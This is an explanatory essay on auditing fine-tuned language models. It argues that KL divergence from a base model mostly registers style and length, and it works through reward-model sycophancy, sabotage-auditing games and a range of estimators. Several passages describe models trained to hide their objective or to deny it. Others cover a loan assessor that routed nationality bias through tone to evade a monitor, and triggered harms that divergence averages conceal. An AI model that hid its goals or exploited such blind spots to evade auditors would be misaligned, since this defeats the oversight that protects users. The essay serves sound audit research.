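# Why output divergence from a base model misleads as a measure of implanted intent

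## What is being compared, and what would count as implanted intent?

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and this set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. To produce an answer, the software draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Two models can produce the same text even if their distributions differ. For example, both may continue a sentence with the same word while one gives some rare alternative ten times the probability that the other does.

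Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far less data than it was first trained on. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, or to change how an existing assistant behaves. The model they start from is called the base model, even if it is already a chat assistant, and the result is called the fine-tuned model.

An auditor receives a fine-tuned model and wants to know whether its training gave it a hidden goal. Often the auditor can also run the base model but has no description of what the fine-tuning was for. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup, running both models on general web text and assuming no knowledge of the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model may have several unknown behaviours, some as harmless as a change of tone, and the harmful ones may appear only in contexts nobody has thought to try.

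### Why compare with the base at all

Ordinary safety tests put prepared questions to a model, and can detect only what their designers built them to measure, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. In model diffing, the auditor instead runs two models on the same inputs and treats any difference as a candidate finding, without having to guess in advance what to look for. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) likens this to the way programmers review a large program as a series of small changes. Researchers hope to find "unknown unknowns" this way, though *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) treats such findings as a first step that needs validation by other methods.

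Fine-tuning also takes much less computation than the original training, so its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) makes this argument and opens with the example of OpenAI releasing an extremely sycophantic model update. Comparing the update with the previous version might have caught the problem.

The simplest way to compare the two models is to compute a divergence, a single number for how far apart their distributions over text are. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which averages how much the models' probabilities differ on text that one of them generated. It is easy to compute and requires no theory of what went wrong, though working without such a theory is also a weakness.

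Kempf and colleagues give an example of the differences a divergence score would have to summarise. They compared a chat model from the Qwen family with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuned version is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known problem so that they can test audits on it. The team collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, had software propose descriptions of the differences, and checked the descriptions on 500 further prompts. The description "gives harmful advice" identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68.1 tokens compared with 495.8 for the original. A score pooled over all this text reflects both changes, so an auditor can't tell from the score alone which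 change produced it.

### Style, topic and disposition

Suppose a user writes, "My laptop has become slow. What should I do?" The base model gives a plain answer. Fine-tuning could change that answer in at least three ways.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Base model | Close the programs you are not using and restart it. If that does not help, check how full the disk is. |
| Only the style changed | Ugh, slow laptops are the worst! Shut whatever you don't need, then reboot. Still crawling? Take a peek at your storage! |
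| Only the topic changed | Close the programs you are not using and restart it, as a baker clears the bench before the next cake. If that does not help, check how full the disk is. |
| Only the disposition changed | Close the programs you are not using and restart it. If that does not help, buy a new one. |

Style is how something is said, including its wording, length, formatting and tone. The chatty answer changes almost every phrase of the original, yet the user would do exactly the same things with the laptop. Topic is what the text is about. The baker example shows an effect that Kocher and colleagues describe, in which a model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking assigns the word "cake" a higher probability in unrelated contexts. Disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation. The answer that ends in a purchase keeps the base model's tone and subject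 and changes only one short clause. It changes the fewest words of the three, but it is the only one that costs the user money.

The boundaries are less clear than in the table. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour and includes stylistic preferences, along with biases and value alignment. This is sensible, since a habit of writing in bullet points is also a stable tendency. For an audit, though, it is more useful to keep "disposition" for how the model handles a situation, such as what it recommends, refuses or leaves out.

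A model can also act on a disposition through its style. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model came to summarise disfavoured applicants in more critical language. An auditor who filtered out tone as mere style would have discarded the evidence of this bias.

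### From an odd answer to an end

One recommendation to buy a new laptop is weak evidence of implanted intent, because models draw their answers at random from a distribution and the base model would occasionally write the same sentence. Even a regular pattern can mislead. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) cites a problem known from human psychology, where some respondents tend towards one end of the scale whatever the question, so their answers are systematic but don't reflect the trait being tested.

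To claim a disposition, an auditor has to name a condition and a tendency, for example that when people ask about faulty devices, this model recommends replacement more often than its base does. Google DeepMind's team instructs its automated auditor to report differences this way, with both the behaviour and precisely when it occurs. The condition also matters for measurement because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe, a single propensity score depends on the mixture of situations in the test. A test without faulty devices would give the laptop model a score of zero.

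A disposition is still different from an end, such as making the user spend more. The same model might advise one user to keep a streaming service they are considering cancelling, and suggest a caterer to another who is planning a picnic. These answers share no vocabulary or subject, but both lead the user to spend more. If a device costs more to repair than to replace, a habit of recommending replacement predicts that the model will advise buying a new one, while a tendency towards whatever makes the user spend more predicts that it will advise repair. An auditor can tell which of the two the training produced only from cases like this, where the habit and the end predict different advice.

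Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the same separation with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation becomes more plausible. They classify a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice as conditioned, because the name is a trigger (the input condition under which the behaviour appears) and the wrong answer is probably a reflex. For harder cases, they place the model in closely related situations, change one thing and observe how the behaviour changes. They are not confident that this always works, and they allow that the goals of current language models may be underdetermined, meaning that no fact settles what they are. *Functional Emotion Without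 Character* (2026) lists many mechanisms that can produce the same well-behaved answer, including a stable representation of the relevant value, a shortcut tied to signs of being under evaluation, and a strategically deceptive policy.

An audit can proceed without settling whether a language model can have intentions in the sense that people do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews rival theories of belief and desire, which disagree about AI systems. A psychofunctionalist, for example, may deny that an AI system has desires because its internal constitution differs so much from a human's. For an audit, implanted intent is a disposition towards a particular end that training put into the model, by design or by accident, and that shows across situations. This definition concerns what the model does and would do, and implies nothing about deliberation or experience. It follows the advice in *Lessons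 from a Chimp* (2025) to be careful with mental vocabulary where experiments have not established the mental state.

### A model with a known hidden objective

The fullest worked example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in 2025 by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained an objective into a model, so they knew what the objective was. Their starting point was the reward model, a second AI that developers train to imitate human judgement and then use to score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can get higher scores by exploiting them.

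The team invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette. The team generated many synthetic blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented the 52 mistakes as fact, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. This alone did not make the model exploit the mistakes. In a further stage of training, the team reinforced it for exploiting 47 of them and left out the other five. In parallel, the team trained the model never to admit why it behaved as it did.

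The fictional list of errors includes behaviours involving chocolate, variable names in Python code, and health answers that fail to recommend a doctor. Nothing connects these behaviours except the information that reward models score them highly. If training had produced 47 separate habits, there would be no reason to expect the model to exploit the five omitted errors as well. Because it did, Marks and colleagues concluded that it had an objective, which they called reward-model sycophancy.

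The synthetic documents described language models exploiting these errors, so the model might have been imitating the AI in the documents without any general tendency to seek high scores. The team also tested errors that the documents had never mentioned, and the results are evidence against mere imitation. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The model reads several news articles, one of which reports a preference, say for bullet points, and then answers a question about a different article. In some versions the preference belongs to reward models, in others to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Over the course of training, the gap between how often Haiku followed a preference attributed to reward models and how often it followed the same preference attributed to someone else grew by 11 percentage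 points. A change of style or topic would not easily explain this modest effect, because the requested style is identical in both conditions.

The replication, which shares several authors with the original study, also shows how far a model's disposition can depart from what its trainers intended. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the same documents, then tried two ways to teach it to exploit the errors. Training on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers produced a model that also exploited the held-out errors. Training the model to imitate the high-scoring answers strengthened the trained habits, but the model exploited the held-out errors less often than before that stage, possibly because of a flaw in how the researchers had filtered the data. The researchers intended the same objective both times, but at most one of the two methods produced it. Even the more successful model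 showed only a small effect in the news-article test, with largely overlapping error margins.

A model's behaviour can also differ from its makers' intentions in other ways. OpenAI presumably did not intend to train a model that flattered its users. Other researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model to assume that its user is female, but neither of the two methods that Kempf and colleagues tried could find this assumption in its answers to ordinary prompts. Both methods instead found shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken answers. Google DeepMind's automated auditor got the same result with this model, and the team suspects that intended behaviour alone is a poor description of model organisms in general. An audit for implanted intent therefore examines the model itself. Its makers' aims are useful evidence about where to look, but the model may have an intent they did not want.

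Marks and colleagues then gave their sycophantic model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. The behaviours were easy to notice but hard to interpret. For example, the model put chocolate in a sushi recipe, and when an auditor asked why, it answered that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Three teams found the objective. Their key discovery was the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes, using a tool that splits a model's internal activity into interpretable components, but searching the training data by meaning later proved equally good at finding the relevant documents.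 Marks and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking of four teams, and against expecting real training data to contain such a convenient explanation. Later work has still adopted the game as a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reused it to test automated auditors, and *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours.

A later game at Anthropic bears more directly on the problem of using a single score. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and compared them with two benign fine-tuned models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts and scored them for various kinds of bad behaviour. A human auditor who read the most suspicious transcripts correctly identified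 all five models within two hours, but the average scores singled out only one saboteur. The other two looked no worse than the benign models, probably because the diffuse, erratic misbehaviour common to all five obscured the incriminating transcripts in the averages. Even the benign models scored significantly worse than the production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Divergence is a far less specific measure than these misconduct scores, because it registers every change alike.

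Can the distance between a fine-tuned model's outputs and its base model's outputs show that training implanted an intent? If distance alone cannot show this, which comparisons and study designs can distinguish a goal-relevant change from a side effect of training?

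## What does a divergence score add together?

Suppose that a base model puts 10% of its answers in bullet points and that the fine-tuned model does so 90% of the time. The fine-tuned model is then nine times as likely as the base to produce a bulleted answer, and only a ninth as likely to produce one without bullets. To turn this into a KL divergence, an auditor takes the natural logarithm of each ratio and averages the logarithms over the fine-tuned model's own answers, nine in ten of which have bullets:

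0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76

This divergence is in nats, and would be 2.54 bits with base-2 logarithms. The calculation works for any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not show. If the behaviour's rate is b in the base model and a in the fine-tuned model, its divergence is a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

For whole responses the sum has more terms. Write p(y) for the probability that the fine-tuned model gives response y to some prompt, and q(y) for the base model's probability. Then

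KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

where the sum runs over every possible response. The result is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The formula contains only probabilities. It has no term for what a response means or what happens to a user who follows it, so a bullet point and a dangerous instruction enter the sum in the same way.

### Tokens, length and prompts

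A language model produces a response one token at a time, so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. As a result, the KL divergence between two language models equals the expected sum, over all positions in a response, of the divergences between their next-token distributions. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) rely on this theorem in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The fine-tuned model generates the text, and both models give a distribution for the next token at each position. The end of the response also counts as a token, so a habit of stopping early adds to the total.

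A change of style can add less to the score later in a response than at its beginning, because the base model predicts each token from the fine-tuned model's text so far. The chatty answer about the slow laptop starts with "Ugh", which the base model would rarely write. But after "Ugh, slow laptops are the worst!", the base model will probably continue in a similar tone, so the two distributions move closer together. Similarly, most of the divergence in the advice to buy a new laptop falls on the few tokens that introduce the purchase. After those tokens, both models would finish the sentence in much the same way.

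The total depends on the answer's length because it is a sum over tokens. If two models differed by 0.01 nats at every token, a 70-token answer would total 0.7 nats and a 500-token answer 5 nats, although the models would be equally far apart at each step. An auditor can divide by the number of tokens, but then a single important choice contributes less to the score as the answer gets longer. A choice that adds 3 nats at one token adds 0.06 nats per token to the average for a 50-token answer and 0.006 for a 500-token answer.

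Two auditors could report divergence scores almost four times apart for the same text, depending on how they average. Suppose a 50-token answer has a total divergence of 5 nats and a 950-token answer has a total of 9.5. Averaging the two answers' per-token rates gives 0.055 nats per token. Dividing the total nats by the total tokens gives 0.0145, because the long answer supplies 95% of the tokens.

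All of this concerns a single prompt. For models that respond to prompts, researchers report the average divergence over a chosen set of prompts, so the score depends on the mix of situations in the test, as a propensity score does.

### Whose text the auditor scores

Estimating KL(p ‖ q) requires text sampled from the fine-tuned model. Scoring the base model's text estimates KL(q ‖ p), which is usually a different number. The two are easy to confuse because software will accept any text. For example, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* estimates the divergence token by token, but the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the model named as the source. Text from anywhere else still produces a non-negative number, but that number doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

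When an auditor averages the plain log ratio over somebody else's text, the result compares how well the two models predict that text, and differences can cancel. If the fine-tuned model predicts half of a website better than the base does and the other half worse by the same amount, the average is zero, even though the models may differ at every word. To avoid the cancellation, the auditor can compute the full divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, which is never negative. But the total then depends on the website's sentences, and the fine-tuned model might never write anything like them.

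### Estimating the total from samples

Nobody can add up every possible response, because there are infinitely many. The common workaround, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to sample some responses from the fine-tuned model, compute the log ratio for each and take the average. This method is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but individual estimates vary a lot. In the bullet-point example, the true value is 1.76, but an estimate from one sampled answer is either +2.2 or −2.2. The estimate is negative one time in ten, even though KL divergence is never negative.

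Amini and colleagues reduce this noise with Rao-Blackwellisation. The fine-tuned model still writes the responses, but at each position their estimator computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, regardless of which token was drawn. If the first token of an answer decides whether it has bullets, every sampled answer now contributes exactly 1.76 nats for that choice. The estimate still varies between samples because different openings lead to different distributions later. It is unbiased, never negative, and never has a higher variance than the simple method. It also adds little computation, because a model computes its whole next-token distribution anyway.

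The exact calculation has a small advantage for an audit. If the fine-tuned model would begin a harmful reply 1% of the time, the calculation includes that 1% even if no sampled response begins that way. It still doesn't measure what the model would have written after that beginning.

The team tested the estimators by comparing a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews with a version they had fine-tuned to write positive ones. They used the openings of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. The divergence was 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for simple Monte Carlo and 0.11 for the new estimator, so the new one needs roughly half as many samples for the same precision. A popular alternative, proposed by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman in 2020, did far worse, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation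 of 2.54. Its poor results came from rare samples, often negative reviews that were likely under the base model but that the fine-tuned model almost never wrote.

A better estimator gives a more precise total but doesn't show what it consists of. The 6.76 nats could reflect happier verdicts, more exclamation marks, a different length or all of these.

### Splitting the total into style, topic and disposition

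To find out, an auditor could label every response with its style, its topic and the disposition it shows. The labels might be simple, such as chatty or plain, about baking or not, recommends a purchase or does not. Any response has exactly one value of each label, so its probability factors into four parts:

p(y) = p(style) × p(topic | style) × p(disposition | style, topic) × p(y | style, topic, disposition)

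The vertical bar means "given". The base model's probability q(y) factors in the same way. Dividing one by the other, taking the logarithm and averaging over the fine-tuned model's responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

total = KL(style) + KL(topic | style) + KL(disposition | style, topic) + remainder

The remainder is the divergence among responses that share all three labels, for example in their choice of synonyms. Each conditional term is also an average. To get the topic term, the auditor computes topic divergence separately for chatty and plain answers, then weights the two results by how often the fine-tuned model gives each kind. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, choose KL divergence because it splits additively, although they admit that having to pick these weights detracts slightly from this advantage. Since every term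 is an average of divergences, none can be negative, and a change in one term cannot cancel a change in another.

Here is how the sum might look for answers about faulty devices. The rates are invented, and the example assumes that the three labels vary independently in both models.

| Label | Rate in base model | Rate in fine-tuned model | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty tone | 10% | 90% | 1.758 |
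| Comparison with baking | 1% | 5% | 0.041 |
| Advice to buy a new device | 10% | 20% | 0.044 |
| Sum of the three | | | 1.843 |

Fine-tuning doubled the share of users advised to spend money from 10% to 20%, but this change accounts for only 2.4% of the labelled divergence. If the share had stayed at 10%, the sum would have been 1.799, and nobody could tell from that figure alone that the model was harmless.

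The remainder can be larger than the part the auditor has labelled. Suppose the base version of the film-review model continued every opening positively at least one time in ten. The label "positive" could then account for at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however reliably the fine-tuned model wrote positive reviews. The other 4.5 nats or so would have to come from differences within the positive reviews and within the negative ones, even though the training had rewarded only positive sentiment. More detailed labels would move some of this divergence from the remainder into named terms, without changing the total.

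### The order of the labels

The chain rule gives the same total whatever order the labels are taken in, but the individual terms can depend on the order. Suppose that in both models a formal tone and a refusal always occur together, and that fine-tuning raises the rate of both from 10% to 90%. An auditor who takes tone first assigns it 1.76 nats. Refusal then adds nothing, because both models always refuse in formal answers and never in informal ones. An auditor who takes refusal first assigns 1.76 nats to refusal and nothing to tone. Both calculations are correct, but the first auditor reports only a change of style and the second only a change of disposition.

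The link between the labels doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose tone and refusal disagree in 2% of answers, half of them formal answers that comply and half informal answers that refuse, while the rates of formality and refusal each still rise from 10% to 90%. The total is now 1.83 nats. Whichever label is counted first accounts for 1.76 nats, or 96%, and the other accounts for 0.08.

The same problem arises in financial forecasting. When a bank's loss forecast changes between runs, analysts may replace the old inputs with new ones one at a time and record how much the forecast changes at each step. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes this method as exact for the chosen order, though another order can materially change how much is attributed to each input. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff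 among players, which averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. For the formal refusals, it would assign 0.88 nats to tone and 0.88 to refusal.

This removes the arbitrary choice of order, but the shares are equal because the numbers are symmetric. They would be the same whether the developers trained the model to refuse and got formality as a side effect, or the reverse. Budhathoki and colleagues can do better when they know which variables cause which others. To explain a change in all the variables together, they condition each one on its direct causes, which determines the split. They use Shapley values to explain a change in one target variable, where the attribution would otherwise be "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

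An auditor of language models rarely has such a causal map. A model might write formally because it is going to refuse, or a formal opening might make a refusal more likely. The order of the tokens doesn't settle this, since the first token can already depend on both. A prompt that separates the two would help, such as a request for a casual reply to something the model normally refuses. No formula can recover which one the training targeted from the original prompts alone, because tone and refusal always coincide there.

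### A formatting habit against a rare harm

The split is clearest when the two changes are unrelated. Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate of bullet-point use from 10% to 90% on all prompts and also implants a harmful behavior, such as inserting a security flaw into a program. The base model does this once in a million responses. The trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, and the fine-tuned model inserts the flaw 99% of the time when it does. On all other prompts, the fine-tuned model is no more harmful than the base model.

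On a prompt with the trigger, the harmful act contributes

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.000001) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.999999) ≈ 13.6 nats

Averaged over all prompts, this becomes 0.00136 nats. The formatting habit contributes 1.76 nats on every prompt, about 1,300 times as much as the harm.

The logarithm and the average over prompts both shrink the harmful act's contribution to the score. The logarithm compresses large ratios, so an almost million-fold increase in the act's probability adds only eight times as much as the formatting habit, even on the prompt where the act happens. If the base model had committed the act once in a billion responses, the figure would rise only from 13.6 to 20.5 nats. Averaging over prompts then divides the 13.6 nats by 10,000. If the trigger appeared in one prompt out of 100, the act would still contribute only 0.136 nats, one-thirteenth as much as the bullet points.

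Scoring the base model's text would make the harm even less visible. The base model almost always gives the harmless response, and the fine-tuned model still assigns that response a probability of 1%, so the divergence on the trigger prompt drops to 4.6 nats. For the formatting habit, the divergence happens to be 1.76 nats in both directions.

Sampling noise also makes the harmful act's contribution hard to detect. Amini and colleagues sampled ten continuations for each of 512 prompts, and their best estimator still had a standard deviation of 0.03 nats, about 20 times that contribution. They used different models, so the comparison only indicates the scale. A random set of 512 prompts would also have only a 5% chance of including the trigger.

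The numbers in this example are deliberately extreme, but people who train models already know about the weakness they illustrate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared two ways of getting a language model to score well with a reward model. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the original model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so they advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a model. They note that some changes raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-aimed change can substantially alter behaviour.

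Best-of-n sampling shows how little the score depends on the aim. Picking the best of n answers produces a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n if no two answers tie, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. The formula depends only on the number of answers, so always picking the politest of 1,000 produces the same divergence from the original model as always picking the most dangerous.

Divergence scores are useful to developers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, researchers follow KL closely during training because a very large value can reveal a bug or a broken model. They want to know whether a run went roughly as planned, so it doesn't matter much which behaviour changed. Gao and colleagues also found clean, predictable trends when they used a single method of optimisation.

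### What a small score rules out

A small score is more informative than a large one because it limits how much any feature of the responses can have shifted. The chain rule splits the total divergence into terms that cannot be negative, so the divergence of any label or combination of labels cannot exceed the total. This result, the data-processing inequality, holds for every label an auditor could compute from a prompt and its response, including ones nobody has thought of. If the total is 0.001 nats, no style, topic or disposition has shifted by more than 0.001 nats on average over the measured prompts.

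Pinsker's inequality says that the probability of any event, such as "the response contains a security flaw", differs between the two models by at most √(KL/2), where KL is in nats. Suppose the harmful act is the only thing that fine-tuning changed, so the total is 0.00136 nats. Then the frequency of any event can have changed by at most 2.6 percentage points over the measured prompts as a whole. The true change in the rate of the harmful act is about 0.01 percentage points, so the limit is correct but very loose.

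For rare events, the data-processing inequality gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality. If the base model commits the harmful act once in a million responses and the total divergence is 0.00136 nats, the fine-tuned model can commit it in at most about three responses out of 10,000. Its actual rate is one in 10,000. An auditor who knows the base rate of a specific harm can therefore learn much more from a small total than they could with Pinsker's inequality alone.

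At high scores, the limits exclude almost nothing. Pinsker's inequality allows any change in an event's probability once the total reaches 2 nats. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter above 1.594 nats. For the formatting habit, at 1.76 nats, it limits the change in any event's probability to 0.91, compared with 0.94 from Pinsker. The actual change is 0.80. For the film-review model, at 6.76 nats, the limit is 0.999.

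A high total also doesn't imply that any single choice changed much. If two models differ by 0.01 nats at each token of a 500-token answer, the total is 5 nats. But Pinsker's inequality limits the change in a token's probability at any one position to 7 percentage points on average. A slight preference for some synonyms over others, repeated several hundred times, could produce the whole total.

Both inequalities apply to the measured prompts as a whole. With 10,000 equally weighted prompts, an average of 0.00136 nats can come from 13.6 nats on one prompt and zero on the rest, which is the pattern the harmful act produces. To bound the change on a particular kind of prompt, an auditor has to divide the average by that kind's share of the set. If the share is one in 10,000, almost any average an auditor could realistically measure allows behaviour on those prompts to reverse completely.

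A divergence score doesn't limit how much the model can differ from its base on prompts outside the measured set. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing a trigger that occurs in one prompt out of 10,000. If the sample misses the trigger, the harmful act adds nothing to the measured divergence, even with perfect estimation. The model will still commit the act 99% of the time when a user types the trigger.

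## Where does the divergence of real fine-tuned models lie?

The last example used invented, deliberately extreme rates, so it doesn't show whether style also outweighs disposition in real fine-tuned models. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave an early answer by comparing chat assistants with their base models one token at a time. They had the assistant answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the assistant's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

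Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The reported shifted share for three pairs of small Llama 2 and Mistral models was 5% to 7%. The shifted tokens were mostly discourse markers and stock phrases, such as "However", "Thank", "Here" and the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder. In one answer about dogs, the name Chihuahua and the breed's weight and length were at unshifted positions, so the base model would have supplied the same facts once the answer was under way. The KL divergence per token also fell as answers went on, as expected if the base model picks up the assistant's tone from the text so far.

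Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mainly teaches a model the language style of an assistant. As evidence, they showed that base models prompted with just three worked examples scored close to the fine-tuned assistants, and sometimes higher, on the team's own test.

The frequently shifted tokens that the team counts as stylistic also included "cannot", "sorry" and the beginning of "apologise". This complicates the conclusion, because a refusal is a disposition, since it determines whether the user gets any help. If one model begins its reply to a risky request with "Sorry" and another begins with "Sure", most of the difference between them may be in that first word. An auditor who removed stylistic tokens before computing a divergence would remove that word too.

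Base ranks are also a coarse measure. A token whose probability rises from 40% to 99% counts as unshifted if the base model already ranked it first. The 5% to 7% figure measures how often the assistant's preferred word was unlikely under the base model. One position can contribute several nats to the divergence and another almost none, so the figure doesn't measure how much of a KL score came from style.

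Two later experiments suggest that discourse markers shift easily whatever the cause. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compares two copies of a Qwen model with identical weights, only one of which has the solution to a mathematics problem in its prompt. A few stylistic tokens still showed much higher KL divergence than the mathematical ones. To use the divergence as a training signal, the researchers had to cap each token's contribution so that style didn't dominate. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the largest shifts on words such as "But", "So" and "Wait". It tested a positive and a negative version of the extra information, and the two lists of the 50 tokens most prone to lose probability shared 47 entries. Writers can usually replace such words without changing the meaning, so almost any influence alters the odds among them, and high divergence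 on "But" is weak evidence of any particular cause.

### Short answers and rare harm

Kempf and colleagues used two methods to describe in words how two models' answers differ, instead of counting tokens. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups similar differences and summarises each group. In the second, another model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder splits that model's internal activity into interpretable features to show which are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

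The team tested each description by giving a language model judge new pairs of answers, without telling it which model the description was expected to fit. The judge decided whether the description fitted one answer better than the other. These judgments show how often the description applies at all and, when it does, how often the better fit is the answer from the expected model. These were some of the results for the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

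| Description of the fine-tuned model's answers | Share of prompts where it applied | Right model, where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| False or unsupported information | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Potentially harmful or counter-intuitive advice, often oversimplified | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |

The fine-tuned model's answers were about a seventh as long as the original model's, so the judge could easily detect the change in length. Neither 3.4% nor 17.2% is the true share of harmful advice, which is harder to measure because the broader of the two descriptions also covers advice that merely goes against common practice.

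Earlier work had combined the two numbers into one score, the frequency multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). The shorter answers score 0.73 and the narrower description of harm scores 0.034, a ratio of about 21 to 1. The team keeps the numbers separate because the combined score can't distinguish a rare behaviour that always identifies the right model from one that is always present but barely helps identify it. They also had three language models rate how valuable each finding would be to a practitioner, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings reversed the order, with 1.67 for the shorter answers, 2.67 for the narrower description of harm and 4.33 for the broader one.

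For the Gemma model trained to assume a female user, the description "significantly shorter and more concise" applied to 83.0% of the prompts and was right 97.3% of the time. These figures are almost the same as for the risky-advice model, although the two models have different bases and unrelated trained behaviours. An auditor who knew only that the answers had become shorter could not have told the two models apart.

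Short answers in the training data are the most likely explanation, though the team did not test this. Researchers can also misjudge a model's dispositions because of response length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A few good examples seemed to correct this almost at once, but the effect was largely an artefact of response lengths in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

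### The behaviour that did not appear

Kempf and colleagues wanted to find out why neither method had detected the Gemma model's assumption about its user. They first confirmed that the fine-tuning had worked. When asked what to wear to a wedding, the model did assume that the user was a woman. They then had another language model rate how likely each of their 1,000 prompts was to bring out such an assumption, and only 57 seemed suitable.

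For these 57, the team sampled 200 answers from each model. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models, and the original model's overall rate was if anything slightly higher. A larger test, on 513 prompts picked from nearly 20,000, also found no difference. The assumption still sometimes appeared. When a user asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco, 30% of the fine-tuned model's answers assumed the user was a woman, and one gave advice that began "As a woman". The judge was also unreliable. It treated the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as general cultural advice in another.

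So the trained behaviour was almost absent from the text the team had collected, while the side effects appeared throughout. A divergence score for those prompts would have reflected the brevity, repetition and broken endings, but almost nothing of what the model had been trained to do. Questions about clothes might have produced a different result, but the team would have needed some idea of what to look for to choose them.

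### Searching for the points of greatest disagreement

An auditor could try to get around the averaging by looking only at the tokens where the divergence peaks. Kempf and colleagues tried this as well. They took answers written by one model, ran both models over the text, and gave each position the score

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL is the divergence between the two next-token distributions, approximated from the 20 most probable tokens. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the distributions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so it is near zero when a model is almost certain of the next token. Dividing by it removes positions where both models are merely unsure. The team called the highest-scoring positions fork tokens. From each one they let both models continue 20 times, and asked a language model to describe how the continuations differed.

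Some examples come from two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a later preview. At one point where their outputs diverged, the preview put a formula between double dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the stable release used single dollar signs in all 20. At another, one version used headings and the other used bold text. The other differences found were mostly small variations in wording, and none was more interesting.

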